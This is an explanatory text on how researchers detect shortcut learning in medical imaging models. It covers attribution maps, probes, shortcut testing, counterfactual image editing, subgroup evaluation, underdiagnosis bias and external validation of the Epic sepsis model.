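Control experiments can show that something other than the disease contributes to a model's score, but they rarely identify it. Researchers have other methods for finding the feature responsible. A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a prediction. More convincing methods change the information available to the model and measure the effect. Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues, in *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, reviewed 173 papers from 2010 to 2024 and concluded that most machine-learning studies of medical images neither test for shortcuts nor report on them.

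### How attribution maps work

An attribution map, also called a saliency map or heat map, scores each pixel by how much it contributed to one prediction. One way to make such a map, called occlusion, is to cover a small patch of the image, record how much the output changes, and repeat for every patch. Haynes used occlusion to test COVID-19 models and found that those pretrained on other chest X-rays depended less on areas outside the lungs than those pretrained on everyday photographs.

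Other methods use the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. A gradient taken only at the finished image can mislead. Once a model is almost certain, brightening the decisive pixel hardly changes the output, so that pixel looks unimportant. Expected Gradients, the method used in the best-known audit of COVID-19 models, avoids this by blending the image with reference images. The score of pixel i is

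φ_i = average of (x_i − x′_i) × ∂f/∂x_i, with the gradient taken at x′ + α(x − x′),

where f is the model's output, x is the image, x′ is a reference image, and α is a random number between 0 and 1 that sets the blend. The average runs over many reference images and values of α.

Suppose a model's output is 5 × marker brightness + 2 × lung opacity. In the reference images these inputs average 0.1 and 0.4, and in the patient's image they are 1.0 and 0.5. The marker's score is 5 × (1.0 − 0.1) = 4.5, and the lung's is 2 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 0.2. The scores add up to 4.7, which is how much higher the patient's output is than the average output for the reference images.

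### The COVID-19 X-ray models

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt the kind of network that many groups had published that year and trained it on two datasets. The first followed common practice, with 408 COVID-19 images from journal articles and websites and 112,120 images without COVID-19 from a single US hospital. The second, which was meant to be better, had 1,596 COVID-19 images from several hospitals around Valencia in Spain and 96,270 other images from one hospital in the same region.

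The networks had AUROCs above 0.99 on held-out images from the dataset they were trained on. On the other dataset, the AUROCs were 0.76 and 0.70, depending on which dataset was used for training. The networks lost about half of their advantage over guessing in one case and about 60% in the other. Drawing both groups of patients from the same region did not prevent this drop.

A drop like this can have causes other than reliance on artefacts, and the researchers tested some of them. Images from journal articles may show more obvious disease than images labelled by a PCR test, so the researchers counted a Valencia image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The drop remained, as it did when they used simpler networks. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the team audited hundreds of models and the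 choice of architecture made little difference.

The attribution maps sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also frequently highlighted arrows that journal authors had drawn on the pictures and the letters that radiographers place on an X-ray to mark left and right. The style of these letters differed between the sources. In one COVID-19 image the brightest areas were the bottom corners, and in another only the diaphragm was highlighted.

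DeGrave and colleagues then trained a generative adversarial network to make images without COVID-19 resemble those in the COVID-19 group, and the reverse. The network made the lungs more or less cloudy, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added and removed letters and changed the edges of the images. The classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the opposite class, so the alterations included features that the classifiers used, but the test doesn't show which ones because the lungs and the letters changed together.

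To separate them, the researchers edited images by hand. They swapped the letters between an image with COVID-19 and one without. This raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 about a million-fold for the image without the disease, enough to turn a risk of 0.01% into one of 99%, and lowered the odds about 280-fold for the other image. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the odds for the COVID-19 image as much as the letters did, and only four raised the odds for the other image more. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of an image, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 group, raised the odds about 700-fold.

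The external scores of 0.70 and 0.76 also overstate how well the models diagnose COVID-19. Networks could recognise the patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray in both datasets, and the position of the shoulders differed in a similar way in both. External validation does not reveal shortcuts that work in both datasets. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from signs of COVID-19.

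### Why a plausible map proves little

The maps in this audit were useful because they suggested experiments. They highlighted the letters, which would be a suspicious feature for a diagnostic model to depend on, and swapping the letters showed whether it did. A map that highlights the lungs doesn't suggest a similar experiment, and it is weak evidence that the model is sound.

A map of the image regions a model relied on doesn't show which property of those regions mattered. The glaucoma network in *Mask of Truth* was given only the optic disc, so any map would have highlighted the right place, yet the network could reach a perfect score from the size of the visible patch. Other shortcuts aren't confined to one region. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) showed that the contrast and sharpness of a chest X-ray, which depend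 on the machine and its settings, can act as shortcuts for COVID-19. Both affect the whole image, including the lungs.

In *An automated COVID-19 triage pipeline using artificial intelligence*, saliency maps highlighted lung lesions but did not indicate that the model would perform worse on external data. The model's AUROC was 0.925 on internal data, but 0.839 and 0.798 on two external sets. Differences between the patients may account for the drop, so it doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut.

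A paper may also print four heat maps selected from thousands, and a reader who knows the diagnosis will find a reason why the highlighted spot makes sense.

### Comparing maps across a whole dataset

Reading maps by eye fails altogether when the shortcut is something people cannot see, such as the signs of a patient's sex in a brain scan. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, replace inspection with a statistical comparison called OSCAR. To test for a shortcut through sex, it uses three networks:

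- the model under test;
- a baseline that learned the same diagnosis from data in which the disease was about equally common in men and women;
- a network that learned to predict sex from those balanced data.

The auditor computes an attribution map for each network on every test image and divides the images into regions, such as the squares of a grid or the parts of an anatomical atlas. For each network, the auditor ranks the regions within each image by their average attribution, and uses each region's median rank over all the images to produce one overall ranking.

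If the tested model relies on sex, its ranking should resemble that of the sex predictor. Some resemblance is likely anyway, because all three networks may depend on the middle of the picture. One of OSCAR's measures is therefore a partial correlation, which discounts what both networks share with the baseline. The usual formula is

(r_TS − r_TB × r_SB) / √((1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_SB²)),

where r is the correlation between two rankings, T is the tested model, S is the sex predictor and B is the baseline. If r_TS is 0.7, r_TB is 0.6 and r_SB is 0.5, the partial correlation is 0.4/0.69, or 0.58. Most of the resemblance then remains after the correction. Permutation tests show whether chance could explain a value that high.

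Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on photographs of celebrities, chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection and brain MRI scans. The X-ray task was to detect fluid around the lungs, the MRI task was to detect Alzheimer's disease, and sex was the possible shortcut in both. The correlations were stable across random seeds and changed with the strength of the link between sex and diagnosis in the training data. The auditor doesn't need anyone to mark suspicious regions in advance, but does need the sex of every patient in the training data, enough patients to build a balanced set, and the computing time for two extra networks.

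Achara and colleagues describe the evidence as correlational. Two networks can depend on the same region for different reasons. On a chest X-ray, one might use the lower lungs because breast tissue overlies them, and another because fluid collects there. OSCAR also inherits the weaknesses of whichever map method it uses.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, trained to predict an attribute such as the hospital or the patient's sex from a frozen network's embedding. The new last layer that identified the scanner in the fetal ultrasound study was a probe. If a probe does better than chance on new patients, the network encodes the attribute. The method takes little compute and needs only the embeddings and a record of the attribute.

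But a model that encodes a feature does not necessarily use it, as *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* clearly shows. Brown and colleagues trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs, some on data in which patients with fluid were on average 11.2 years older than the others, and some on data in which the two groups had similar ages. They then selected networks of both kinds that encoded age about equally well, with a probe error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Despite the similar probe errors, performance differed by 1.6% per decade of patient age in the networks trained on similar ages and by 47% in the others.

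A failed probe is also inconclusive, because a linear probe can miss information that a more flexible one finds. A probe can succeed by recognising the disease, so auditors should run it separately on patients with each diagnosis, as with G-AUDIT.

Probes can also show where in the network a shortcut arises. In *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going*, Boland, Goatman and colleagues (2024) used prediction depth, the layer count by which Murali and colleagues measured difficulty, to identify the layers where a shortcut's features appear. A shortcut's visual complexity was correlated with prediction depth and with how much the model relied on the shortcut.

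*SHORTKIT-ML* combines more than 20 detection methods, including probes, clustering and comparisons of performance between groups. It treats a shortcut as present when

I(E; A | Y) > 0,

meaning that the embedding E still carries information about the attribute A among patients with the same label Y. By the terms used here, that is a definition of encoding. An alarm from the toolkit is a reason to test for use.

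The developers first tried 12 of the methods on artificial embeddings in which two groups of people differed by a known amount. When the groups did not differ, three methods raised an alarm every time. Five methods raised an alarm at a weak difference of 0.2 standard deviations, and eight did at 0.8 or more. The other four never did, because they need information about training or predictions that artificial embeddings lack. Requiring seven methods to agree removed the false alarms, but would also have missed the weak difference.

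The developers then applied 13 methods to 2,000 chest X-rays from CheXpert, encoded by seven pretrained networks, and about 1,500 from MIMIC-CXR, encoded by four. For sex in CheXpert, six to eight methods raised an alarm. Excluding the three that always do, three to five of the remaining ten raised one in CheXpert, and two or three did in MIMIC-CXR. Age and race produced identical patterns of alarms within every network, which the developers attribute to yes-or-no thresholds that hide real differences.

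### Artefacts that nobody recorded

Probes and OSCAR can test only attributes that someone thought to record. *Ensuring medical AI safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) describes Reveal2Revise, which starts without a list of attributes. The method finds artefacts, marks the images that contain them, and later retrains the model.

1. Software searches the attribution maps or the network's internal activations for unusual groups of images. In a collection of skin photographs, one group might consist of pictures with a sticking plaster, which appear mostly with harmless moles.
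2. A person looks at the group and decides whether the shared feature is medical or an artefact.
3. From a small set of images with and without the artefact, the software estimates a direction h in the embedding that represents it. This direction is known as a concept activation vector.
4. Every other image gets a score, h · a(x), where a(x) is its list of activations in the chosen layer. A high score suggests that the artefact is present.
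5. A person checks the highest-scoring images and corrects the labels, and the software estimates the direction again.
6. A heat map computed for that direction, instead of for the diagnosis, marks the position of the artefact in each image.

Ranking the images saves most of the work, because an annotator can concentrate on the likely cases instead of searching the whole collection for plasters. Pahde and colleagues tested the method on detecting melanoma in skin photographs, abnormalities of the digestive tract, enlarged hearts on chest X-rays, and heart disease in electrocardiograms. They report finding both artefacts that were already in the data and artefacts that had been inserted on purpose.

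The second step depends on human judgement. Anyone can recognise a plaster, but a slight shift in brightness from a different scanner may go unnoticed, and step 6 can't mark it because it has no specific location in the image. A direction can also mix an artefact with a medically relevant feature. For example, Pahde and colleagues note that a network may represent colour patterns that indicate melanoma together with natural variation in skin tone. A high score in step 4 again shows only that the network encodes the artefact. A variant replaces the activations with each unit's contribution to a particular diagnosis, which links the score more closely to the prediction.

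### Shortcut testing

Brown and colleagues tested whether encoding an attribute matters by varying how strongly a network encodes it and observing the effect on the network's errors. They call this shortcut testing. The network has one output that predicts disease and another that predicts age, and both share the same earlier layers. During training, the developer multiplies the age output's corrections to those shared layers by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes the layers encode age more strongly, while a negative one pushes them to discard it.

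The researchers trained 125 networks per experiment, using 25 factors with five random seeds each. For each network, they measured the AUROC for the disease, the error of a probe for age, and how much sensitivity and the false-positive rate changed with the patient's age. This variation with age should rise and fall with the strength of the age encoding if the network uses age as a shortcut, but not if the encoding is incidental.

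| Task and training data | Average age gap between classes | Correlation of age error with unequal performance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fluid around the lungs, original data | 3.1 years | −0.22 (p = 0.016) |
| Fluid, age gap enlarged | 11.2 years | −0.67 (p < 0.001) |
| Fluid, ages balanced | about none | 0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Acne | 18.6 years | −0.18 (p = 0.075) |

A negative correlation indicates a shortcut, because a smaller age error means the model encodes age more strongly. Enlarging the age gap raised the average AUROC for fluid from 0.882 to 0.901 but made the networks far less fair, so choosing networks by AUROC alone would have favoured the less fair ones.

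The test also detected that networks for recognising an enlarged heart used race as a shortcut. For this task, some of the 125 networks were fairer than the original and just as accurate.

The acne result shows why a strong association between age and a condition does not prove that a model relies on age to diagnose it. Patients with acne were much younger than the others, the networks encoded age, and they missed acne considerably more often in older patients. But changing the age encoding did not systematically change that gap. The networks may have been trained on too few older patients with acne, or the condition may look different in them. In either case, more data on these patients would help, but removing age from the network would not.

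The test did not find a shortcut for acne, but one may still exist. The correlation (−0.18) was close to the one that counted as a shortcut in the original chest X-rays (−0.22), and the two results fall only narrowly on opposite sides of the usual significance threshold.

*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* describes other limits of its test. The test can show whether a shortcut is present, but not how large its effect is. Its results are unreliable if the factor does not change the encoding across a wide range, or if some groups of patients are too small to measure their error rates. It also requires the training data and many rounds of training, so a hospital cannot run it on a product it has bought. Finally, it evaluates a training procedure, and any single model produced by that procedure may differ.

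### Changing one feature at a time

Counterfactual editing means changing one feature of a patient's image, keeping everything else the same, and seeing how the model's output changes. In the two-hospital example, erasing the metal marker from an X-ray taken at hospital A would lower the output from 0.40 to 0.05. Because the edit leaves the lungs unchanged, the marker must be responsible for the drop.

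DeGrave and colleagues did this by hand, but a developer can train an image generator to make such edits in thousands of pictures. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) uses a diffusion model, which creates images by gradually removing noise, to add or remove a suspected shortcut. The average change in the prediction measures how much the classifier depends on the shortcut. The new images don't need diagnoses, because the test compares the classifier's predictions for two versions of the same picture.

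The edited feature can also be another disease. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) built an editor that adds a finding to a real chest X-ray from a written instruction. They added one finding to images that had none and recorded how the predictions for all the others changed. In every model they tested, the predictions for unrelated findings changed. Adding fluid in the lungs (oedema), for example, changed the prediction for hernia. In one large pretrained model, Ark+, adding a lung mass raised the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points in the ranking of predictions. In another, ElixrB, predictions of pneumonia and oedema rose by 58 to 75 points. Such models seem to respond partly to general signs of illness.

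The reliability of these figures depends on how well the image editor worked. Two radiologists reviewed 800 edited images and judged 93% of them realistic. They also judged that, for six of the eight findings, the editor had added the requested finding in 89 to 99% of cases. The rate was only 76% for emphysema and 70% for lung nodules, so the researchers dropped both.

More seriously, the editor often added findings that the instruction had not requested. An enlarged heart appeared in 92% of images when the instruction asked for oedema, and in 35 to 50% for each of the other findings. Oedema appeared in 46% of the images that should have shown only an enlarged heart. A model that reports an unrequested enlarged heart may therefore be right. The image generator had learned from MIMIC-CXR, where diseases often occur together, and may have reproduced those combinations. The hernia result is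 harder to explain this way, since unrelated findings seldom appeared without being requested. A stricter analysis would have radiologists label every edited image and would count only the rises in findings that they cannot see.

Some newer editors have been tested for this side effect. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) checks whether an edit that should change nothing leaves the image unchanged, and whether reversing an edit restores the original. It also uses separate classifiers to check that the intended feature has changed and the others have not. When the paper's editor, RadCF, switched the direction from which an X-ray was taken, the direction was correct in 99.6% of images and the patient's sex still matched in 94.8%. An older type of generator preserved sex in only 73.4%. The presence or absence of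 fluid around the lungs still matched in only 72.6% of RadCF's images. All four editors compared scored between 71% and 76% on this, so much of the shortfall may come from the classifier used to check it.

A developer can use two controls from these studies. One is to pass images through the editor without requesting an edit and check whether the predictions still change. The other is DeGrave and colleagues' random patch, which shows how much any disturbance of that size affects the output.

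Another approach is to edit the network's internal activations instead of the image. Souza, Winder and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying biases in a multicenter MRI database for Parkinson's disease classification*, had asked whether a Parkinson's classifier might be recognising the centre that made the scan. Vigneshwaran, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Shortcut Utilization in Deep Learning Disease Classification through Counterfactual Analysis*, tested this on MRI scans of 426 people with Parkinson's disease and 409 healthy people from nine centres. They trained a generative model to remove information about one attribute at a time from the classifier's second-to-last layer. Removing information about the centre lowered the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.65, which eliminated more than a third of the classifier's advantage over guessing, while removing information about sex changed the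 AUROC by only 0.004.

The result for sex serves as a control, showing that the procedure does not always damage the classifier. Removing information about the centre may still have removed some information about the disease, which is a risk whenever the proportion of patients differs between centres. Even so, the experiment measures how much the classifier relies on the shortcut, which neither a probe nor shortcut testing does.

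### Which method to use

The choice of method depends largely on what the auditor has access to. Someone with only a finished model and some images can make maps and edit the images, but shortcut testing requires retraining the model. The methods also work well together: an auditor can use a map or a probe to identify a suspect feature, then edit images to test whether the model uses it.

| Method | What it needs | What it can establish | How it fails |
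| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attribution map | The model and some images; gradient methods also need its internal calculations | Where an image influenced one prediction | Does not show which property mattered; misses shortcuts without a location; invites selective reading |
| OSCAR | Maps, a recorded attribute, balanced data and two extra networks | That the model depends on the same regions as a predictor of the attribute | Two networks can use one region for different reasons |
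| Probe | Embeddings and a recorded attribute | That the network encodes the attribute | Says nothing about use; a simple probe can miss information |
| *SHORTKIT-ML* | Embeddings, diagnoses and recorded attributes | Agreement between many signs of encoding | Some of its methods always raise an alarm; agreement can miss weak effects |
| Reveal2Revise, detection steps | Access to the network's layers and a person to judge the groups | Which images contain an artefact that the network encodes, including one nobody had recorded | People overlook subtle artefacts; a direction can mix artefact and disease |
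| Shortcut testing | Training data, a recorded attribute and many retrained networks | That unequal performance follows the encoding of the attribute | Does not measure the size of the effect; weak shortcuts can pass |
| Editing images | The model's outputs and a reliable editor | How much one feature changes the prediction | The editor changes other features as well |
| Editing activations | Access to the network's layers, a recorded attribute and a generative model | How much of the score depends on the attribute | May remove information about the disease too |

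## Testing patient groups and other hospitals separately

Editing an image shows whether a model uses a feature that someone already suspects. Developers can also look for faults that nobody suspects yet by measuring the model's performance separately for each patient group and hospital. This requires only the model's predictions and some facts about the patients, but developers can easily choose the wrong groups or draw overly strong conclusions from small ones.

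### Collapsed lungs with a drain in place

A pooled AUROC is an average. If a share w₁ of the ill patients belongs to one group and w₂ to another, and the model ranks both against the same healthy patients, then

pooled AUROC = w₁ × AUROC₁ + w₂ × AUROC₂.

Suppose 95% of patients with a disease have a common form that the model recognises well (AUROC 0.95), and 5% have a rare form that it cannot recognise at all (0.50). The pooled AUROC is 0.93, which doesn't reveal the failure on the rare form. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues call this hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019). The data contain groups of cases that nobody has labelled, and the model does worse on some of them. Serious forms of a disease are often rarer than mild ones, so the model may well do worse on the patients who most need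 a diagnosis.

Their best-known example is pneumothorax, in which air around the lung makes it collapse. Doctors usually treat it by inserting a tube, called a chest drain, to let the air out. A radiologist reviewed the errors of a network trained on the ChestX-ray14 collection and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then checked every pneumothorax in the test set and found a drain in 80% of them. The network's AUROC was 0.94 for patients with a drain, 0.77 for those without, and 0.87 overall. (By the formula above the overall figure should be 0.91, so the calculations probably used slightly different sets of images.)

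Doctors had already diagnosed and treated the patients with drains. The network did worst on untreated pneumothorax, which can be fatal. A hospital that relied on the overall score would have greatly overestimated how well the network would perform on new patients.

Patients with drains may also have had larger or more obvious collapses, so the gap does not prove that the network relies on the drain. Erasing the drains from the images would test whether it does. Whatever the cause of the gap, 0.77 is the relevant figure for a doctor deciding whether to use the network.

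### Choosing the groups

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find such groups. In the first, a specialist lists the important subtypes in advance and labels them in the test set. They did this for a hip-fracture detector with an AUROC of 0.994. It detected 98% of fractures overall, but only about 90% of subtle fractures and 91% of cervical fractures, which occur in a less common location. This method finds only subtypes the specialist thinks of, and labelling them takes time.

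The second way is to look for a pattern in the model's errors, which is how the radiologist found the chest drains. The reviewer doesn't need to guess the subtypes beforehand but has to notice them, which can be hard because a rare subtype may contribute only two or three errors.

In the third method, software groups ill patients with similar embeddings into clusters, and a person compares a cluster with many errors to one with few. This worked well on the collapsed lungs, where 17% of the images in the high-error cluster showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. But on bone and joint X-rays, it barely separated any of the known subtypes. For instance, metal implants appeared in 29% of the images in one cluster and 26% in the other, although the network did far better on images with implants (AUROC 0.98) than on those with worn joints (0.76).

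According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), clustering can miss the technical flaw that causes a model's errors. Training encourages a network to ignore differences that don't help its task, so the embedding may not separate images by that flaw. Groups based on hospital records can also miss such flaws, because nobody records most details of how an image was made. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) likewise points out that the information available to developers does not always match the groups on which models fail.

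A sensible list of groups to test starts with the patients a mistake would harm most, such as those with early, subtle or untreated disease. It then includes groups defined by how the data were collected (machine, department, direction of the X-ray) and by patients' traits, including combinations such as older women. Some groups are defined by biology, such as the tumours of one grade that Dawood and colleagues scored separately.

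### How many cases a group needs

A group's sensitivity depends only on its ill patients, and there may be very few of them. If the model detects a share p of n ill patients, an approximate 95% confidence interval (the Wilson interval) runs between

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The table applies this to groups in which the model detects 90% of the ill patients.

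| Ill patients in the group | Detected | 95% interval for sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9 | 60% to 98% |
| 20 | 18 | 70% to 97% |
| 50 | 45 | 79% to 96% |
| 200 | 180 | 85% to 93% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 88% to 92% |

With 20 ill patients, the result is compatible with a model that misses almost a third of cases and with one that misses hardly any. Even 20 can be hard to find. If the disease affects 2% of people and the group makes up 5% of the population, an ordinary sample needs about 20,000 people to include 20 ill members of the group, and 200,000 to include 200. Developers can instead recruit extra ill patients from the group. This doesn't distort the measured sensitivity if the new patients are typical of ill people in the group, but it makes the measured precision useless.

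Testing many small groups also produces false alarms. If a model truly detects 95% of cases in every group, it still has about a one in four chance of missing at least two cases in a group of 20. Across ten such groups, the chance that this happens in at least one is about 95%. Developers should therefore fix the list of groups before they see the scores, and check any surprising result on new patients.

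### Underdiagnosis in chest X-rays

The most cited study of demographic groups examines how often models wrongly label sick patients as healthy. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained networks on three large public collections, separately and combined, with 707,626 images in total. One label, "no finding", meant that the X-ray showed none of the listed diseases. They defined the underdiagnosis rate as the share of patients with a disease whom the network labelled "no finding". If a hospital used such a network to decide whom doctors see first, these patients would go to the back of the queue.

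In MIMIC-CXR, the only one of the collections that recorded race and insurance, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and those on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people with low incomes. Patients in two of these groups often had even higher rates; Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than White women. A newer model trained on both images and text has similar gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports a difference of about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

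The networks underdiagnosed some groups more often than others, and overdiagnosed those same groups less often. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that this rules out simple noise, which would have increased both kinds of error. The networks were biased towards labelling these patients healthy.

Unlike in the other collections, men and patients over 80 had the highest underdiagnosis rates in ChestX-ray14. The researchers suggest small numbers as one reason, since the test set had only 37 "no finding" images from patients over 80. The collection also comes from a research hospital that admits only people with illnesses its doctors are studying, so its patients are unusual.

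### Gaps that need no faulty model

Differences in prevalence can also cause a gap in error rates. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model takes age into account and flags everyone with a risk of at least 50%. The signs of disease are equally clear in older and younger patients, but 60% of the older patients and 20% of the younger ones are ill. If the strength of the signs follows a bell curve, the results are as follows.

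| | Older | Younger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Ill patients the model calls healthy | 11% | 38% |
| Healthy patients the model calls ill | 21% | 5% |
| Share of patients called healthy who are ill | 18% | 9% |

The younger patients have more underdiagnosis and less overdiagnosis, as in the X-ray study, even though the model ranks both groups equally well and all the risks it predicts are correct. This happens because a younger patient needs stronger signs to reach a risk of 50%. The last row, however, favours the younger patients. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found such a reversal in their data, in favour of women and younger people, and attribute it to differences in prevalence.

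So the pattern rules out noise, but it does not show that a network learned something false. The gap is still harmful, because in the example 38% of the ill younger patients go home undiagnosed. A lower threshold for younger patients would find more of them but also cause more false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues are wary of separate thresholds because a small group has too few patients to set one reliably, the number of thresholds multiplies with every trait added, and people do not describe their own race consistently.

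Labels are another possible source. Software had extracted them from radiologists' reports, and nobody had checked whether it worked equally well for every group. If radiologists overlook disease more often in some patients, a network that correctly detects it will be marked wrong. In the bone and joint X-rays, only 60% of the images with worn joints carried the label "abnormal", so label errors may partly explain the low AUROC of 0.76 for that group.

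The way patients enter a dataset can also create a gap between groups. If young people have an X-ray only after an injury and older people have one at every admission, "ill" covers different diseases in the two groups. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that the ill patients their networks missed were more likely to have a lung lesion, and less likely to have fluid around the lungs, than ill patients in general. A network will miss more cases in a group where hard-to-detect diseases are more common, even if it detects each disease equally well in every group.

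To narrow down the cause of a performance gap between groups, an auditor can compare prevalence, calibration and AUROC within each group, then have specialists relabel a sample of images without knowing each patient's group. If the gap shrinks with better labels or among patients with the same disease, correcting the network is probably the wrong remedy.

### Fairness that does not travel

Networks may also rely on a patient's race, age or sex. *Possible Bias in Supervised Deep Learning Algorithms for CT Lung Nodule Detection* describes experiments in which networks recognised race in several kinds of scan, including chest CT, and still did so on outside data. The information was not confined to one part of the image, so cropping could not remove it. The networks still recognised race after the researchers had degraded the images until experts could no longer tell that they were medical.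 A radiologist looking at the same image cannot tell that a network is using race.

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* examines whether networks that encode such traits more strongly are also less fair. The researchers trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR with different settings and correction methods. For each network, they measured how well a probe could read a trait from the embedding and how much the rate of missed disease differed between groups. The two measures were strongly correlated for age when the networks predicted "no finding" (0.82), and more weakly for sex when they predicted pneumothorax (0.59). Some gaps between age groups reached 30 percentage points.

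This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a training setting that strengthens the encoding may widen the gap through some other effect. Shortcut testing is a more direct test because it varies the encoding deliberately.

Several correction methods worked well on patients from the same source as the training data. For enlarged hearts, ordinary networks had a gap of 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Corrected networks nearly closed this gap with a similar AUROC. For "no finding", however, networks with fairer error rates tended to have larger differences in calibration between groups.

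The improvement in fairness often failed to carry over to other hospitals. In five of the 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a trait, the networks that were fairer on MIMIC-CXR were less fair on outside data. In three more, the link between fairness on MIMIC-CXR and fairness on outside data was positive but weak. Overall AUROC carried over much better, so a hospital that checked only overall performance could miss a loss of fairness.

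For example, one network misclassified ill women and ill men as healthy at almost the same rate on the collection used for training. At a new hospital, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men. No test on the original patients could have predicted these unequal increases.

A developer without outside data can choose the model whose embedding contains the least information about the trait. Across 42 outside tests, this led to smaller gaps between patient groups, on average, than choosing the model that had been fairest on the developer's own data. The rule does not replace a test at the hospital that will use the model.

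### Pneumonia at a third hospital

Zech and colleagues (2018) made hospital shortcuts widely known with a study that trained networks to detect pneumonia on X-rays from two US hospitals. About 34% of patients at one hospital had pneumonia, compared with about 1% at the other. Predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.86 on the combined data. A network trained on both hospitals reached 0.93 on held-out images from them but 0.815 on images from a third. Networks could also classify X-rays by hospital almost perfectly.

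Training on both hospitals raised the average score on their combined patients, compared with training on either alone. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) examined whether the higher average came with lower accuracy for some patients. They used four public X-ray collections, each from a different hospital, and nine labels. For every pair of hospitals, they compared a network trained on one with a network trained on both, testing each network on patients from both hospitals. They divided the test patients into four groups (ill and healthy at each hospital) and recorded the lowest accuracy among the groups.

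In 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), adding the second hospital's data lowered this worst accuracy, even though it made the training data more like the test data. The two-hospital example shows the likely reason. The metal marker doesn't help a model predict pneumonia while all the pictures come from hospital A, but it does once the developer adds pictures from hospital B, where pneumonia is rare.

A network that relies on the hospital should become more accurate for patients the shortcut classifies correctly (ill patients at A, healthy ones at B) and less accurate for the others. Compton and colleagues found this pattern in 37 of the 47 cases. One network could also identify the correct hospital out of four 73% of the time from a square of 8 by 8 pixels at the centre of the X-ray.

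Part of the harm may come from the classification threshold. For pneumonia, the median accuracy in the worst group was 0.16, which suggests that the networks classified most of the ill patients as healthy, as happens when a disease is rare and the threshold is left at the default of 50%. Adding a hospital with few cases lowers the predicted risks further. The harm was greatest when the added hospital had a much lower prevalence, which fits both this explanation and the shortcut explanation. Choosing a threshold for each network separately would help to distinguish between them.

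The researchers also tried discarding healthy patients from the hospital with the lower prevalence until both hospitals had the same share of ill patients. This was better than leaving the data unbalanced in 45 of the 47 cases where adding the second hospital had done harm, but it beat training on one hospital in only 33 of them. Balancing worsened results in 26 of the 61 cases where the second hospital had helped, probably because it threw away data. A developer offered a second dataset should therefore train with and without it, and compare results for each of the four groups as well as the average.

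### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a maker of electronic health records, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* describes a 2021 external validation by Wong, Otles and colleagues that found an AUROC of 0.63, a sensitivity of 33% and a precision of 12%. At those rates, for every 100 patients with sepsis, the model correctly flags 33 and raises about 240 false alarms.

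*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUROC in external validations at other hospitals ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. One suspected fault was that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model's predictions partly reflected that suspicion.

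Epic released a second version in 2022 in response to the criticism. It uses gradient boosting instead of logistic regression, and each hospital can adjust it using data from its own past patients. Epic's own tests at three sites gave AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still had the old one.

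*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest independent test so far. It covers 227,091 visits to four US health systems, each of which had first adjusted the model to its own patients. For each system, the researchers chose the threshold at which the model detected 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
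| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold (score from 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| AUROC before clinicians acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Median lead over clinicians, hours | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

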